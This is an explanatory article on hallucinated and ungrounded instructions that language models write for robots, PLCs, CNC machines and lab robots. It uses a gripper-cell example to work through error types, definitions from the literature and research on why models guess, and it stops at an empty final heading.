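# Hallucination and grounding failures when language models generate instructions for physical machines

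## How a language model comes to direct a machine

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a user interface. Engineers and researchers now also use these models to write instructions for physical machines, including plans for robots, programs for factory controllers, cutting paths for machine tools, pipetting scripts for laboratory robots and repair steps for technicians. These instructions can read well but still be wrong. A *hallucinated instruction* names an object, command, parameter or state that does not exist in the machine or scene. *Grounding* means tying an instruction's words to the actual machine, scene, document or sensor reading they should refer to. Grounding can also fail when the instruction names a real object but the wrong one.

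The damage an error does depends a good deal on what lies between the model's text and the machine's moving parts. This varies by machine, and sometimes there is less in between than a newcomer would expect.

### Text, one token at a time

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The teaching slides *Transformers and Large Language Models* give the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once "Charles" has been added to the answer, "Darwin" is the most probable next token.

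A model generates a line of control code in the same way. After `GripperClose :=`, the token `TRUE` is probable because similar lines in the training text continue that way. The gripper itself does not affect the calculation. A sensor reading, a parts list or a compiler's error message can influence the next token only if somebody arranges for the model to receive it.

### A gripper cell

The example here is a small production cell, enlarged from a case that *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce its benchmark of machine-written control programs. A conveyor carries workpieces to an end stop. A gripper hangs above the stop on a lift, which raises and lowers it and travels sideways along a rail. Two bins, A and B, stand under the rail. The controller has four outputs and eight sensors.

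| Part | Output | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | `ConveyorRun`: TRUE runs the belt | `PartAtStop`: a workpiece lies at the end stop |
| Gripper | `GripperClose`: TRUE closes the jaws, FALSE opens them | `GripperOpen`: jaws fully open; `PartHeld`: jaws closed on a workpiece |
| Lift, up and down | `LiftDown`: TRUE lowers, FALSE raises | `LiftIsDown`, `LiftIsUp` |
| Lift, sideways | `LiftTarget`: 0 for the conveyor, 1 for bin A, 2 for bin B | `AtConveyor`, `AtBinA`, `AtBinB` |
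| Bins A and B | none | none |

At the start the lift is up and over the conveyor, and the gripper is open. Moving one workpiece to bin A then takes eight steps:

1. Run the conveyor until `PartAtStop` is TRUE, then stop it.
2. Lower the lift and wait for `LiftIsDown`.
3. Close the gripper and wait for `PartHeld`.
4. Raise the lift and wait for `LiftIsUp`, with `PartHeld` still TRUE.
5. Set `LiftTarget` to 1 and wait for `AtBinA`.
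6. Lower the lift and wait for `LiftIsDown`.
7. Open the gripper and wait for `GripperOpen`.
8. Raise the lift, wait for `LiftIsUp`, set `LiftTarget` to 0 and wait for `AtConveyor`.

Each wait ends on a sensor reading. In the case from Kim and colleagues, the program instead waits a fixed time between closing the gripper and raising the lift. If gripping takes longer than that, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands came in the right order. The bins have no sensors, so a program for this cell cannot test whether a bin is full.

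### Robot plans

For robots, the model mostly writes at the level of "pick this up, put it there". *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, describes language models mainly as high-level planners, and *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) likewise reports that recent work increasingly has them split a command into sub-goals and leaves the low-level motion to other software. (Some newer models output robot actions directly, as Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics*, note.)

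*ADM-Planner* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots with arms, illustrates the layers. The model receives the goal, the robot's position and the object it is holding, the task rules, a list of available skills with their arguments, and records from the system's memory of the scene. It returns a sequence of skills, such as navigate, approach, grasp, deliver and verify, rather than motor commands. A separate program, the executor, rechecks the next action against the latest memory and then calls a low-level controller, which works out the trajectory, avoids collisions and controls the grasp.

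In the gripper cell, a plan of this kind might be two lines long: `pick(workpiece_1)` and `place(workpiece_1, bin_A)`. The two skills would contain all eight steps and their waits, which an engineer has written and tested once.

Other planners have the model write a program that calls perception and control functions, or search through symbolic actions for a sequence that is geometrically feasible. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), all of these approaches depend on whether skills are available, whether the conditions for executing them are valid, and whether the system can observe their completion.

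### Controller programs and the scan

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors, valves and grippers. Engineers often program it in Structured Text, a language with a Pascal-like syntax that the standard IEC 61131-3 defines. Here is how steps 3 and 4 of the sequence might look:

```
CASE Step OF
  3: GripperClose := TRUE;
     IF PartHeld THEN Step := 4; END_IF;
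  4: LiftDown := FALSE;
     IF LiftIsUp AND PartHeld THEN Step := 5; END_IF;
END_CASE;
```

This code controls the hardware much more directly than a robot plan does. A compiler translates the program, the controller runs it, and the value of `GripperClose` goes almost straight to the valve that moves the jaws. The compiler checks that the program builds, but it has no description of a gripper.

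The PLC runs the whole program over and over, in cycles called scans. In each scan, it reads the inputs, runs the program and updates the outputs (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Compilation Is Not Correctness*). Suppose a scan takes 10 milliseconds and the jaws need 300 milliseconds to close. In the first scan of step 3, the program sets `GripperClose` to TRUE and leaves `Step` at 3 because `PartHeld` is still FALSE. About thirty scans follow with no change. Then the PLC reads `PartHeld` as TRUE, the program sets `Step` to 4, and one scan later the lift starts to rise. The program needs no "wait" command, because `Step` keeps its value from one scan to the next.

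One consequence of the scan is a delay that causes mistakes by people used to ordinary programs and by models trained on them. If an input changes just after the PLC has read its inputs, the change doesn't reach the program until the next cycle. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* gives a response time at the output of 12 milliseconds at best, 20 typically and 26 at worst.

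The other is that the order of assignments matters within a scan. Chen and colleagues give the example of a four-bit shift register, in which each bit should take its neighbour's old value and the first bit takes a new one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the assignments from front to back, so the first bit received its new value, the second copied that new value, and so on. The program compiled, but with all four bits at 1 and a 0 coming in, it produced 0000 instead of 0111.

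Kim and colleagues set out the full loop, including the *plant*, which is the equipment and material that the controller acts on. In slightly simplified notation, with a prime for the value at the next scan:

```
C', Y = Exec(C, X)
P'    = F(P, Y, θ)
X'    = H(P', θ')
```

X stands for the sensor readings, Y for the outputs, C for whatever the program retains between scans, P for the state of the plant, and θ for outside conditions such as a start signal. The first line runs the program once. The second computes how the plant responds to those outputs during one scan interval, and the third converts the plant's new state into sensor readings. P does not appear in the first line, so the program has to rely on X alone. The fixed wait in the gripper case amounts to a guess about P, even though X contained the information the program needed.

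### G-code

G-code is the language of computer-controlled machine tools such as mills and lathes. A line consists of words, each a letter followed by a number. The manual of LinuxCNC, an open-source machine controller, gives the example `G1 X3`. `G1` commands a straight move at the programmed feed rate, and `X3` means that X should be 3 at the end of the move.

An interpreter reads the G-code, and a motion controller coordinates the axes that move the cutter. These layers can correct some problems. For example, if an axis cannot reach the speed that the program asks for, LinuxCNC slows all the axes together so that the tool stays on its path. The operator may also have override controls for feed and spindle speed, and a switch that makes the machine pause at optional stops in the program. None of these features checks whether the path is correct. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025)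 points out that G-code does not represent the geometry of the part, so a controller can follow the programmed path accurately and still drive the tool into a clamp.

An interpreter may also accept commands for equipment that the machine lacks. *Machining Center Overview*, a manual chapter on the G-code dialect RS274/NGC, leaves it to the program to avoid such commands and notes that it would be useful to modify the interpreter to reject them. This is a minor problem for a human programmer who knows the machine. GLLM, which uses a language model to write G-code from plain-language descriptions, adds its own checks and shows the user a simulated tool path before the code is sent to a machine.

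### Scripts for liquid-handling robots

A liquid-handling robot moves measured volumes between small wells on a plastic plate. Opentrons robots run scripts written in Python, and the company's *Python Protocol API* includes a complete example. The script declares the plate, tip rack and pipette and their positions, then gives four commands: pick up a tip, draw 100 microlitres from one well, dispense them into another, and drop the tip. The accompanying text describes a transfer from well A1 to well B1, but the code dispenses into B2. Since both wells exist, the script should run without an error.

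Opentrons supplies several software tools for checking a script before the robot runs it. The simulator described in Opentrons' *Execute and Simulate* runs a script without the hardware and returns a log of the commands. The app described in Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization* analyses every script on import and can show, for example, that a rack will run out of tips before the last transfer. In March 2026, Opentrons (2026) announced a similar visual preview for its Flex robot and said it was meant for checking AI-generated protocols before they reach the laboratory.

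After that, there are very few checks. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the widely used OT-2 liquid-handling robot does not monitor drawing or dispensing, does not detect liquid levels and reports only errors from the Python program. If it draws air instead of liquid, it goes on to the next well. Industrial machines from Hamilton and Tecan, which cost about $100,000 to $300,000, do have pressure-based monitoring.

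### Repair steps

Sometimes a person carries out the model's instructions. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the engineering company Bosch that answers maintenance questions from past maintenance records. It has run on an active production line for more than eight months and handled 10,664 exchanges. A technician reads each repair step, looks at the equipment and decides what to do, without a compiler or simulator to check the step first. The technician is likely to notice when a step refers to a part that plainly is not there, but less likely to catch a wrong torque or a wrong diagnosis, since they may have asked precisely because the answer was not obvious.

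### Preconditions and effects

All of these forms rest on assumptions about the state of the world before and after each action. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to write these assumptions down in robot planning. Helmert's *An Introduction to PDDL* uses the example of a robot that carries balls between two rooms. Before the robot can pick up a ball, it must be in the same room as the ball and its gripper must be free. These requirements are the action's *preconditions*. The *effects* are what the action changes. The gripper now carries the ball and is no longer free, and the ball no longer counts as lying in the room.

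For step 3 in the cell, the preconditions are `PartAtStop`, `AtConveyor`, `LiftIsDown` and `GripperOpen`. The effects are that `PartHeld` becomes TRUE and `GripperOpen` becomes FALSE.

In Helmert's version, the effects follow immediately. Real jaws take time to close, and PDDL can represent that too. In *PDDL Domain and Problem File Example*, from the documentation of ROS, a widely used robot software framework, picking up a block has a duration of 10. Its conditions must hold at the start, and its effects hold only at the end. In between, the robot has been told to grasp the block but is not yet holding anything. The program with the fixed wait raises the lift during that interval.

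### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

Preconditions only help if the names in them refer to something. A *knowledge graph* is a store of facts about particular things, which people usually write as triples of subject, relation and object. Three facts about the cell:

- (`gripper_1`, hangs from, `lift_1`)
- (`PartHeld`, reports on, `gripper_1`)
- (`lift_1`, can reach, `bin_A`)

An *ontology* is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain, the relations they can have and the rules these obey. The classic definition, which *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) traces to Thomas Gruber, is "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, offer a plainer way to tell the two apart. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" is a simple statement, and a graph can hold it as one link. "All capitals are cities" is a statement about every capital,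 and it takes an ontology or a rule to express it. From both together, software can deduce that Santiago is a city. (Usage varies. Hogan and colleagues call the definition of a knowledge graph contentious, and some writers count the ontology as part of the graph.)

For the cell, an ontology might include the rules that anything that reports on something is a sensor and that no sensor is an output. The second fact and the first rule together imply that `PartHeld` is a sensor, so code that tries to switch it on contradicts the second rule. Methods that ground instructions in ontologies build on deductions like this.

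Formalisms differ in how they treat missing facts. In Helmert's PDDL example, any fact missing from the description of the initial state is false. In OWL, the standard web language for ontologies, a missing fact is merely unknown, as Hogan and colleagues explain. If nobody has entered a second gripper, the cell doesn't have one according to the PDDL description, but under OWL it might still have one.

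### Retrieval-augmented generation

Much of what a model would need to know about a machine is in manuals and old records. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches these documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. If an engineer asks for a program for the gripper cell, the search might find the manual page that lists `PartHeld`, and the software would add that page to the prompt with the request. The model then produces tokens as before, but the prompt now contains the right name.

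GLLM retrieves from PDF documents that define the G-code commands and describe the target machine. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the assistant that writes scripts for Opentrons robots draws on the company's documentation and on protocols that its staff have verified. The Bosch system combines retrieval with a knowledge graph. It represents the technician's question and each maintenance record as small graphs, then looks for the records whose graphs are most similar to the question's.

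## What counts as a hallucinated or ungrounded instruction

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean different errors in robots and controllers. Some count only invented names, while others count every plan that fails. Five tests help distinguish these errors: whether the instruction is well formed, everything it names exists, the machine can execute it, it achieves the goal, and it breaks no safety constraint.

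### The five tests in the gripper cell

Suppose the task is to move one workpiece to bin A, and the cell's only safety rule is that the lift must be fully up whenever it moves sideways, so that the jaws can't hit the end stop. Each program in the table passes the tests in the rows above it and fails the test in its own row.

| Test | Part of a program that fails it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | `IF PartHeld THEN Step := 4;` with no `END_IF` | The compiler rejects the program |
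| Everything named exists | `IF GripperClosed THEN Step := 4; END_IF;` | The cell has no such sensor |
| Executable | In step 7: `IF GripperOpen THEN GripperClose := FALSE; Step := 8; END_IF;` | The program waits for the jaws to open before telling them to open, and never gets to step 8 |
| Achieves the goal | `LiftTarget := 2`, then a wait for `AtBinB` | The workpiece ends up in bin B |
| Breaks no safety constraint | In step 4: `LiftDown := FALSE; LiftTarget := 1;` | The workpiece reaches bin A, but the lift travels sideways while it is still rising |

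The existence test is hard to automate because a compiler checks whether the program declares a name, not whether the name refers to any hardware. If the model declares `GripperClosed` as a variable of its own, the program compiles, but the variable stays FALSE and the sequence never leaves step 3. `LiftTarget := 3` also compiles, because 3 is a valid integer, though the cell has no third bin. According to *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026), the robot-swarm system CommandSwarm explicitly separates a parser's acceptance of a plan from the plan's correctness.

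"Executable" means slightly different things for robot plans and PLC programs. A robot's planning software can reject `place(workpiece_1, bin_A)` when the gripper is empty, because the action has preconditions. A PLC has no list of preconditions to check, so it switches whatever outputs the program specifies and keeps scanning even when the sequence is stuck. The test for a PLC program therefore has to be whether the sequence can reach its last step. Kim and colleagues found a program that failed this test from Agents4PLC, a system that uses language models to write and verify control code. The program waited for confirmation that a receiver had the workpiece before releasing it, but the receiver could only confirm after the release. The program had passed the system's own verification because the properties being checked contained the same misreading.

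*SLoSa* (2026), a paper on small planning models for robots, gives compact definitions of the last three tests. A plan's actions a(1) to a(T) take the scene from state s(0) to state s(T). G is the goal and C the set of safety constraints:

```
executable:     s(i-1) satisfies Pre(a(i)) for every i from 1 to T
achieves goal:  s(T) satisfies G
safe:           the whole trajectory satisfies C
```

The goal concerns the final state and the constraints concern the whole route, so a program can reach the goal while violating a constraint, or miss the goal without violating one. Kim and colleagues use a stricter goal test, which includes deadlines and the order of events, but they too record success and safety separately. Each test therefore builds on the previous one only up to executability, after which goal success and safety are separate tests.

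The order in which software applies the tests also affects the statistics. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which trains robot planners to respect safety rules, puts malformed plans and plans with undefined objects into one category, "plan format error", so readers can't tell from its counts how often a model invented something. *SLoSa* counts an executable plan that breaks a constraint as a safety violation, whether or not the plan also misses the goal.

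Instructions that people judge correct can still fail when a robot tries to execute them. In *LLM-based Robot Task Planning with Exceptional Handling for General Purpose Service Robots* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a model broke 100 household commands into robot actions. Human evaluators judged 83 of the results correct, but the robot could fully execute only 69. In one failure, the model passed "object on top" to the search function as the name of an object.

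*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorted errors by type in two household simulators. In one, GPT-4o invented a name in 1% of its action sequences and left out a necessary step in 36%. In the other, Claude 3 Opus invented names in 17% and left out steps in about 13%. Newer models have long since replaced both, but these results suggest that counting invented names is not enough to judge a planner.

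### The mistakes behind a failed test

A failed test shows where an instruction breaks, and different mistakes can break it at the same place.

The most obvious mistake is inventing a name, which makes an instruction hallucinated in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot with eight actions, including "look for obj". If asked for a cola, the model might begin with "find", which is not one of the eight.

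A model also makes a grounding failure when it picks a valid object or action that is wrong for the task. *Robobench* (2025), a benchmark for models that plan for robots, has separate categories for a wrong object (handling a cup when the instruction specifies a book) and a wrong function (pushing instead of pulling).

Or the instruction assumes a state that has not come about. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies this in models that turn camera images and a command directly into motion. It distinguishes three stages:

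- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in empty space.
- In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper travels on to the destination without the object.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

If an object slips out after contact, the slip is not a grasp hallucination, but continuing to the destination without it counts as a transport hallucination. The program with the fixed wait in the gripper cell makes much the same mistake. This is a grounding failure, but everything the program names exists, so a check on names would not catch it.

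The assumed fact can also be about the past. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examines industrial workflows run by several AI agents, calls a step "referential" when it relies on an observation or earlier result that appears nowhere in the record. An example would be a repair plan that cites a pressure test nobody ran. A reviewer who looks only at that step cannot spot the problem.

Not every error is a grounding failure. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world. A model with a correct picture can still choose a poor action (a planning error) or ignore what the user asked for (an instruction-following error). This distinction makes sense in principle but is hard to apply to a finished plan. If a plan tells a robot to take a cup out of a closed cupboard without opening the door, the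 model either forgot that step or assumed the door was open, and the plan looks the same in both cases. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by classifying what is wrong with the plan, here a missing step, regardless of what the model believed.

### What the published definitions leave out

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest definition, under which an output contains a hallucination if it mentions an object that is not in the scene description or a state that is not in the set of states objects can have. Software can check this by comparing lists. In the gripper cell, the check would catch bin C but not a wrong choice of bin B. *HEAL* acknowledges that it does not explore wrong counts, attributes or spatial relations, and it shows that a plan can be free of hallucination and still bad. One model, told to turn on a washing machine that was not in the scene,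 turned on the shower instead. This does not count as a hallucination under *HEAL*'s definition because the shower was in the scene.

*RecipeMasterLLM* (Bozcuoğlu and Liu, 2025) describes a system that writes robot plans in the vocabulary of a knowledge graph, and classifies hallucinations by what is missing from the graph. An unknown individual is a particular thing, such as `gripper_2`, that is missing from the robot's record of its surroundings. An unknown term is a kind of thing, such as `VacuumGripper`, or a relation that is missing from the vocabulary. The distinction is useful for repairs because an unknown individual may be in front of the robot, in which case the record needs updating, but observing the surroundings won't add a term to the vocabulary.

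In both cases the robot's query to the graph usually fails or returns nothing, and the system asks the model for a new plan. But the model can also combine known names incorrectly. In the paper's plan for the request "Serve me a drink", the model classified a mug as a drinking bottle and a table as a bed. Both classes exist in the vocabulary, and the paper presents the plan as usable.

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations in laboratory automation by the stage at which they arise. An *execution hallucination* is a command that ignores the equipment's specifications or rules, such as when to change pipette tips. A *reasoning hallucination* is a mistake in interpreting the procedure, such as a missing step, a wrong order or a misread condition. This second category includes omissions,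 which a comparison of names cannot detect. The classification does not cover the state of the bench, such as whether a tip rack is already empty. Some errors also fit neither category well. For example, the Opentrons script that dispenses into well B2 instead of B1 obeys every rule of the equipment, and its steps are complete and in order.

*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) gives the broadest definition. An *action hallucination* is any action that breaks physical laws or the constraints of the environment, such as a movement through a solid obstacle. A *plan hallucination* is any plan that does so or fails to reach the goal. This definition suits models that output motion, since a joint angle doesn't refer to any object that could be missing. But it makes "hallucination" another word for failure, and an engineer can't tell from a low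 rate whether to improve the parts list, the planner or the motion control.

Liu and colleagues try to unify such definitions. They argue that anyone who uses the word "hallucination" should state a reference world (what is true), a view (the part of that world available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and one false claim makes the output a hallucination. Their example of a model that takes actions is a web agent that clicks a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

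The claims in a machine instruction are hard to identify because they are only implied. An evaluator could read `LiftTarget := 2` as implying only that position 2 exists, or also that the workpiece belongs in bin B, and whether the instruction counts as hallucinated or ungrounded depends on that reading. Liu and colleagues accept that whoever designs the evaluation has to choose.

### Hard cases

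Whether a synonym should count as a hallucination depends on who or what has to read it. Chakraborty and colleagues count synonyms as hallucinations, so a model that writes "bucket" when the scene lists a pail has hallucinated. This standard is right for a compiler or any other software that matches names exactly, which would not recognize `JawsOpen` as the sensor `GripperOpen`. It is too strict for instructions to a technician, who can read "open the jaws" and know what to do.

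The definitions disagree most about the wrong-bin case. Sending the workpiece to bin B is a plan hallucination under Soh and Lim's definition but not a hallucination under Chakraborty and colleagues'. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the model mistook bin B for the one the user meant or identified the right bin and still chose the wrong one, which the program doesn't show. "Grounding failure" is the more useful label here because it requires no theory of what the model believed. It applies because the user's words "bin A" should have led to position 1 and led to position 2 instead.

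Sometimes a model fills a gap with a sensible default, such as a five-second limit for closing the jaws when the user mentions no time limit. *Beyond Final Answers* requires the evidence to contain or imply every value in a step, so a strict reading of its definition makes the five seconds a hallucination. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the value's status is unknown because no fact contradicts it, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. The second classification seems better, because almost every request leaves something open ("Serve me a drink" doesn't specify which object to fetch) and a system that never filled a gap would be of little use. The engineer still needs to be able to see that the model chose the value.

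A model may also copy a faulty manual faithfully. If the manual describes an older version of the cell in which position 1 was bin B, the program will match the manual and put the workpiece in the wrong bin. Measuring hallucination against the manual will show no error. A stated policy for resolving conflicts between sources helps here, and for an instruction that moves a machine, the machine's actual setup has to take precedence over the manual. The cause still matters for the repair, since even a better model would copy the same line until somebody corrected the manual.

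Finally, a plan can be correct when the model writes it and wrong by the time the machine runs it. Suppose an operator takes bin A away to empty it. The bins have no sensors, so the program runs to the end and drops the workpiece on the floor. The list comparison in *HEAL* would miss the error because the description given to the model still includes bin A. A check against an outdated knowledge graph would miss it too. *Physical AI* notes that wrong information about the scene can also invalidate safety rules that software has derived from it, so the safety test may also fail to catch the problem.

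### Visible and silent failures

When a compiler rejects `GripperClosed`, the failure is visible and nothing has moved. An engineer can read the error message, and software can return it to the model for another try. Wang and colleagues' robot abandons a command only after five such failures in a row. In a silent failure, the machine runs the instruction and does the wrong thing without reporting an error.

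Invented names tend to fail more visibly than wrong choices, but whether anyone notices an error also depends heavily on the machine and the surrounding program. If the jaws close on nothing, the program shown earlier for steps 3 and 4 stops the cell because it requires `PartHeld` before continuing, and an operator comes to look. Without those checks, the lift would travel to bin A, open its empty jaws and return for the next workpiece, and a counter in the program would record a delivery.

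Some silent failures are also brief. Chen and colleagues describe a shift-register program whose outputs were wrong for two scans before a reset corrected them. On a real machine, that may be long enough to switch a valve. They examined 157 failures in which programs written by five models ran but behaved wrongly, and checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of STATE16, proposes a stricter definition. A system fails silently if it authorises an action that is invalid in the true state of the world, or any action without sufficient evidence. By the second condition, the fixed wait is a failure even when the jaws happen to close in time. The review gives the example of a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map. The planner proposes a shortcut through an aisle that looks free, and the low-level controller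 may accept the speed command because it relies on the same map.

Running the model again may not expose the error either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when an AI agent repaired software incorrectly, its wrong fixes for a task were nearly identical from run to run. A second model would have helped in some cases, since 16 tasks misled only one of the four models tested, but seven misled at least three. The study covered ordinary software, so its numbers may not apply to machine control. Still, if a model produced the same program for the gripper cell five times, that would be weak evidence that the program is right.

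Error messages can even turn a visible failure into a silent one. If software rejects bin C, the model may try bin B, which exists but is also wrong. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports a similar case. The user wanted two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel, and the model's first plan did that. After the control software reported a collision, the model could respond by sending the trucks one after the other. The new plan was safe and executable, and both trucks arrived. The paper counts this as a failure because the user had asked for parallel movement, but the control software no longer reported an error.

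## Why plausible instructions come out wrong

A model that continues text from common patterns will often write `GripperClosed`, a sensor the gripper cell does not have, because the cell has a `GripperOpen` and many real cells have both. Many errors occur because the model lacks facts like this about the particular machine. Others come from how developers score models, from a shortage of training text in the languages machines use, or from failing to track what earlier steps have done.

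### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations are the ordinary mistakes of a classifier that cannot tell true statements from false ones. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Even if every sentence in that text were true, the pretrained model would still produce some falsehoods.

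The proof turns the language model into a classifier. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, so one can use it to sort answers, accepting those above a threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers. They imagine testing this classifier on a mixture: half valid answers, from the same source as the training text, and half random wrong ones. The model's own error rate then has a lower bound:

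```
err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

- `err` is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong.
- `err_iiv` is the share of the test mixture that the classifier sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- `|V|/|E|` is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- `δ` measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and the total that the source text gives to the same answers.

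If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. The classifier rejects a valid answer when the model gives it too little probability, and a calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other answers below the threshold, almost all of which are wrong.

Suppose a controller has 64 inputs, the electrician wired the `PartHeld` signal to whichever one was free, and the training text does not contain the answer. The question of which input carries the signal then has 63 wrong answers and two valid ones, the true address and "I don't know". A model with no information about the wiring gives each address a probability of 1/64. This is below the threshold of 1/63, so the classifier rejects every address. That is correct for the wrong addresses and incorrect for the true one, which makes `err_iiv` 1/2.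 `δ` is zero because no answer lies above the threshold. The bound is 1 − 2/63, or about 97%, and the model's actual error rate is 63/64, or about 98%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The inequality still holds for it because `δ` would be 1, since the model would put all its probability on a reply that never appears in this example's source text.

Torque values fit the analysis less neatly. The torque for a standard steel bolt depends on its size and grade, and published tables repeat the values, so a model can learn them. But if a manufacturer specifies 3.2 newton metres for the screws in one plastic sensor housing, a model can't derive that number from a general rule. If the plausible values run from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, a random guess has a 1 in 41 chance of being right. The analysis also counts 3.1 and 5.0 as equally wrong, although only 5.0 is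 likely to crack the housing.

The bound on its own doesn't tell anyone how often a model will meet a question like this. For that, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be completely new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For facts without any pattern, the precise version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

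```
err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here `N` is the number of training examples, `sr` is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by `N`, and `|E|` is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, an `sr` of 20%, 63 wrong answers to each question and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 20% − 3.2% − 1.5%, or about 15%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90% and the bound becomes useless. The result therefore applies to very large bodies of text and would give no useful figure for a model trained on one workshop's records.

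Models can also get frequently repeated facts wrong. Book and article references usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the analysis, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If so, a model may get a machine's command wrong even if the command appears in hundreds of manuals.

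### When the model can look the fact up

For their argument, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and that people later ask the same kinds of questions that the text answers. They expect higher error rates where either assumption fails.

Calibration is a more doubtful premise. Pretraining encourages it, because if `δ` were not zero, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions. But later training can move a model away from calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. They point out that anybody could build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

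For machines, the most important premise is that the fact is missing. If software puts the wiring list into the prompt, the model can distinguish the true address from the 63 others by reading the list. The inequality still holds, but `err_iiv` can fall to nearly zero, and then the bound no longer requires any errors. This is the theoretical case for grounding, and it is strong for addresses, part numbers and torque values.

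Retrieval leaves some errors uncorrected. The search may return nothing, or the page for another model of gripper. A document also cannot help when the question itself leaves out what would settle the answer, a problem Kalai and colleagues call latent context. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. The same problem arises in a factory when an operator says "the gripper" and the line has two. Other errors are miscalculations from information the model already has. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the prompt contained the whole word.

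### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make false statements afterward because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A blind guess at the address of `PartHeld` then has an expected score of 1/64, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests software repairs and scores "I don't know" the same as a faulty repair.

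Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is the better model if judged only by accuracy, but it gives wrong answers nearly four times as often, which would usually matter more for instructions to a machine.

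One proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. If a collision does 99 times as much harm as a correct instruction does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

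Stating the penalty is not enough. Kalai and colleagues gave instructions that stated it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no stated penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard lowered Gemini's correct answers from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. For most machines, that reduction in wrong answers would easily justify the loss of correct ones, but the model would score lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

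These experiments show that scoring changes which system looks better, but not that years of such scoring caused today's models to guess. That second claim is a plausible argument about how developers respond to leaderboards, and it applies equally to any benchmark of control programs that counts only the programs that pass. On such a benchmark, a model that stopped to ask which input carries `PartHeld` would get the same score as one that made up an address.

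### The choice between answering and abstaining

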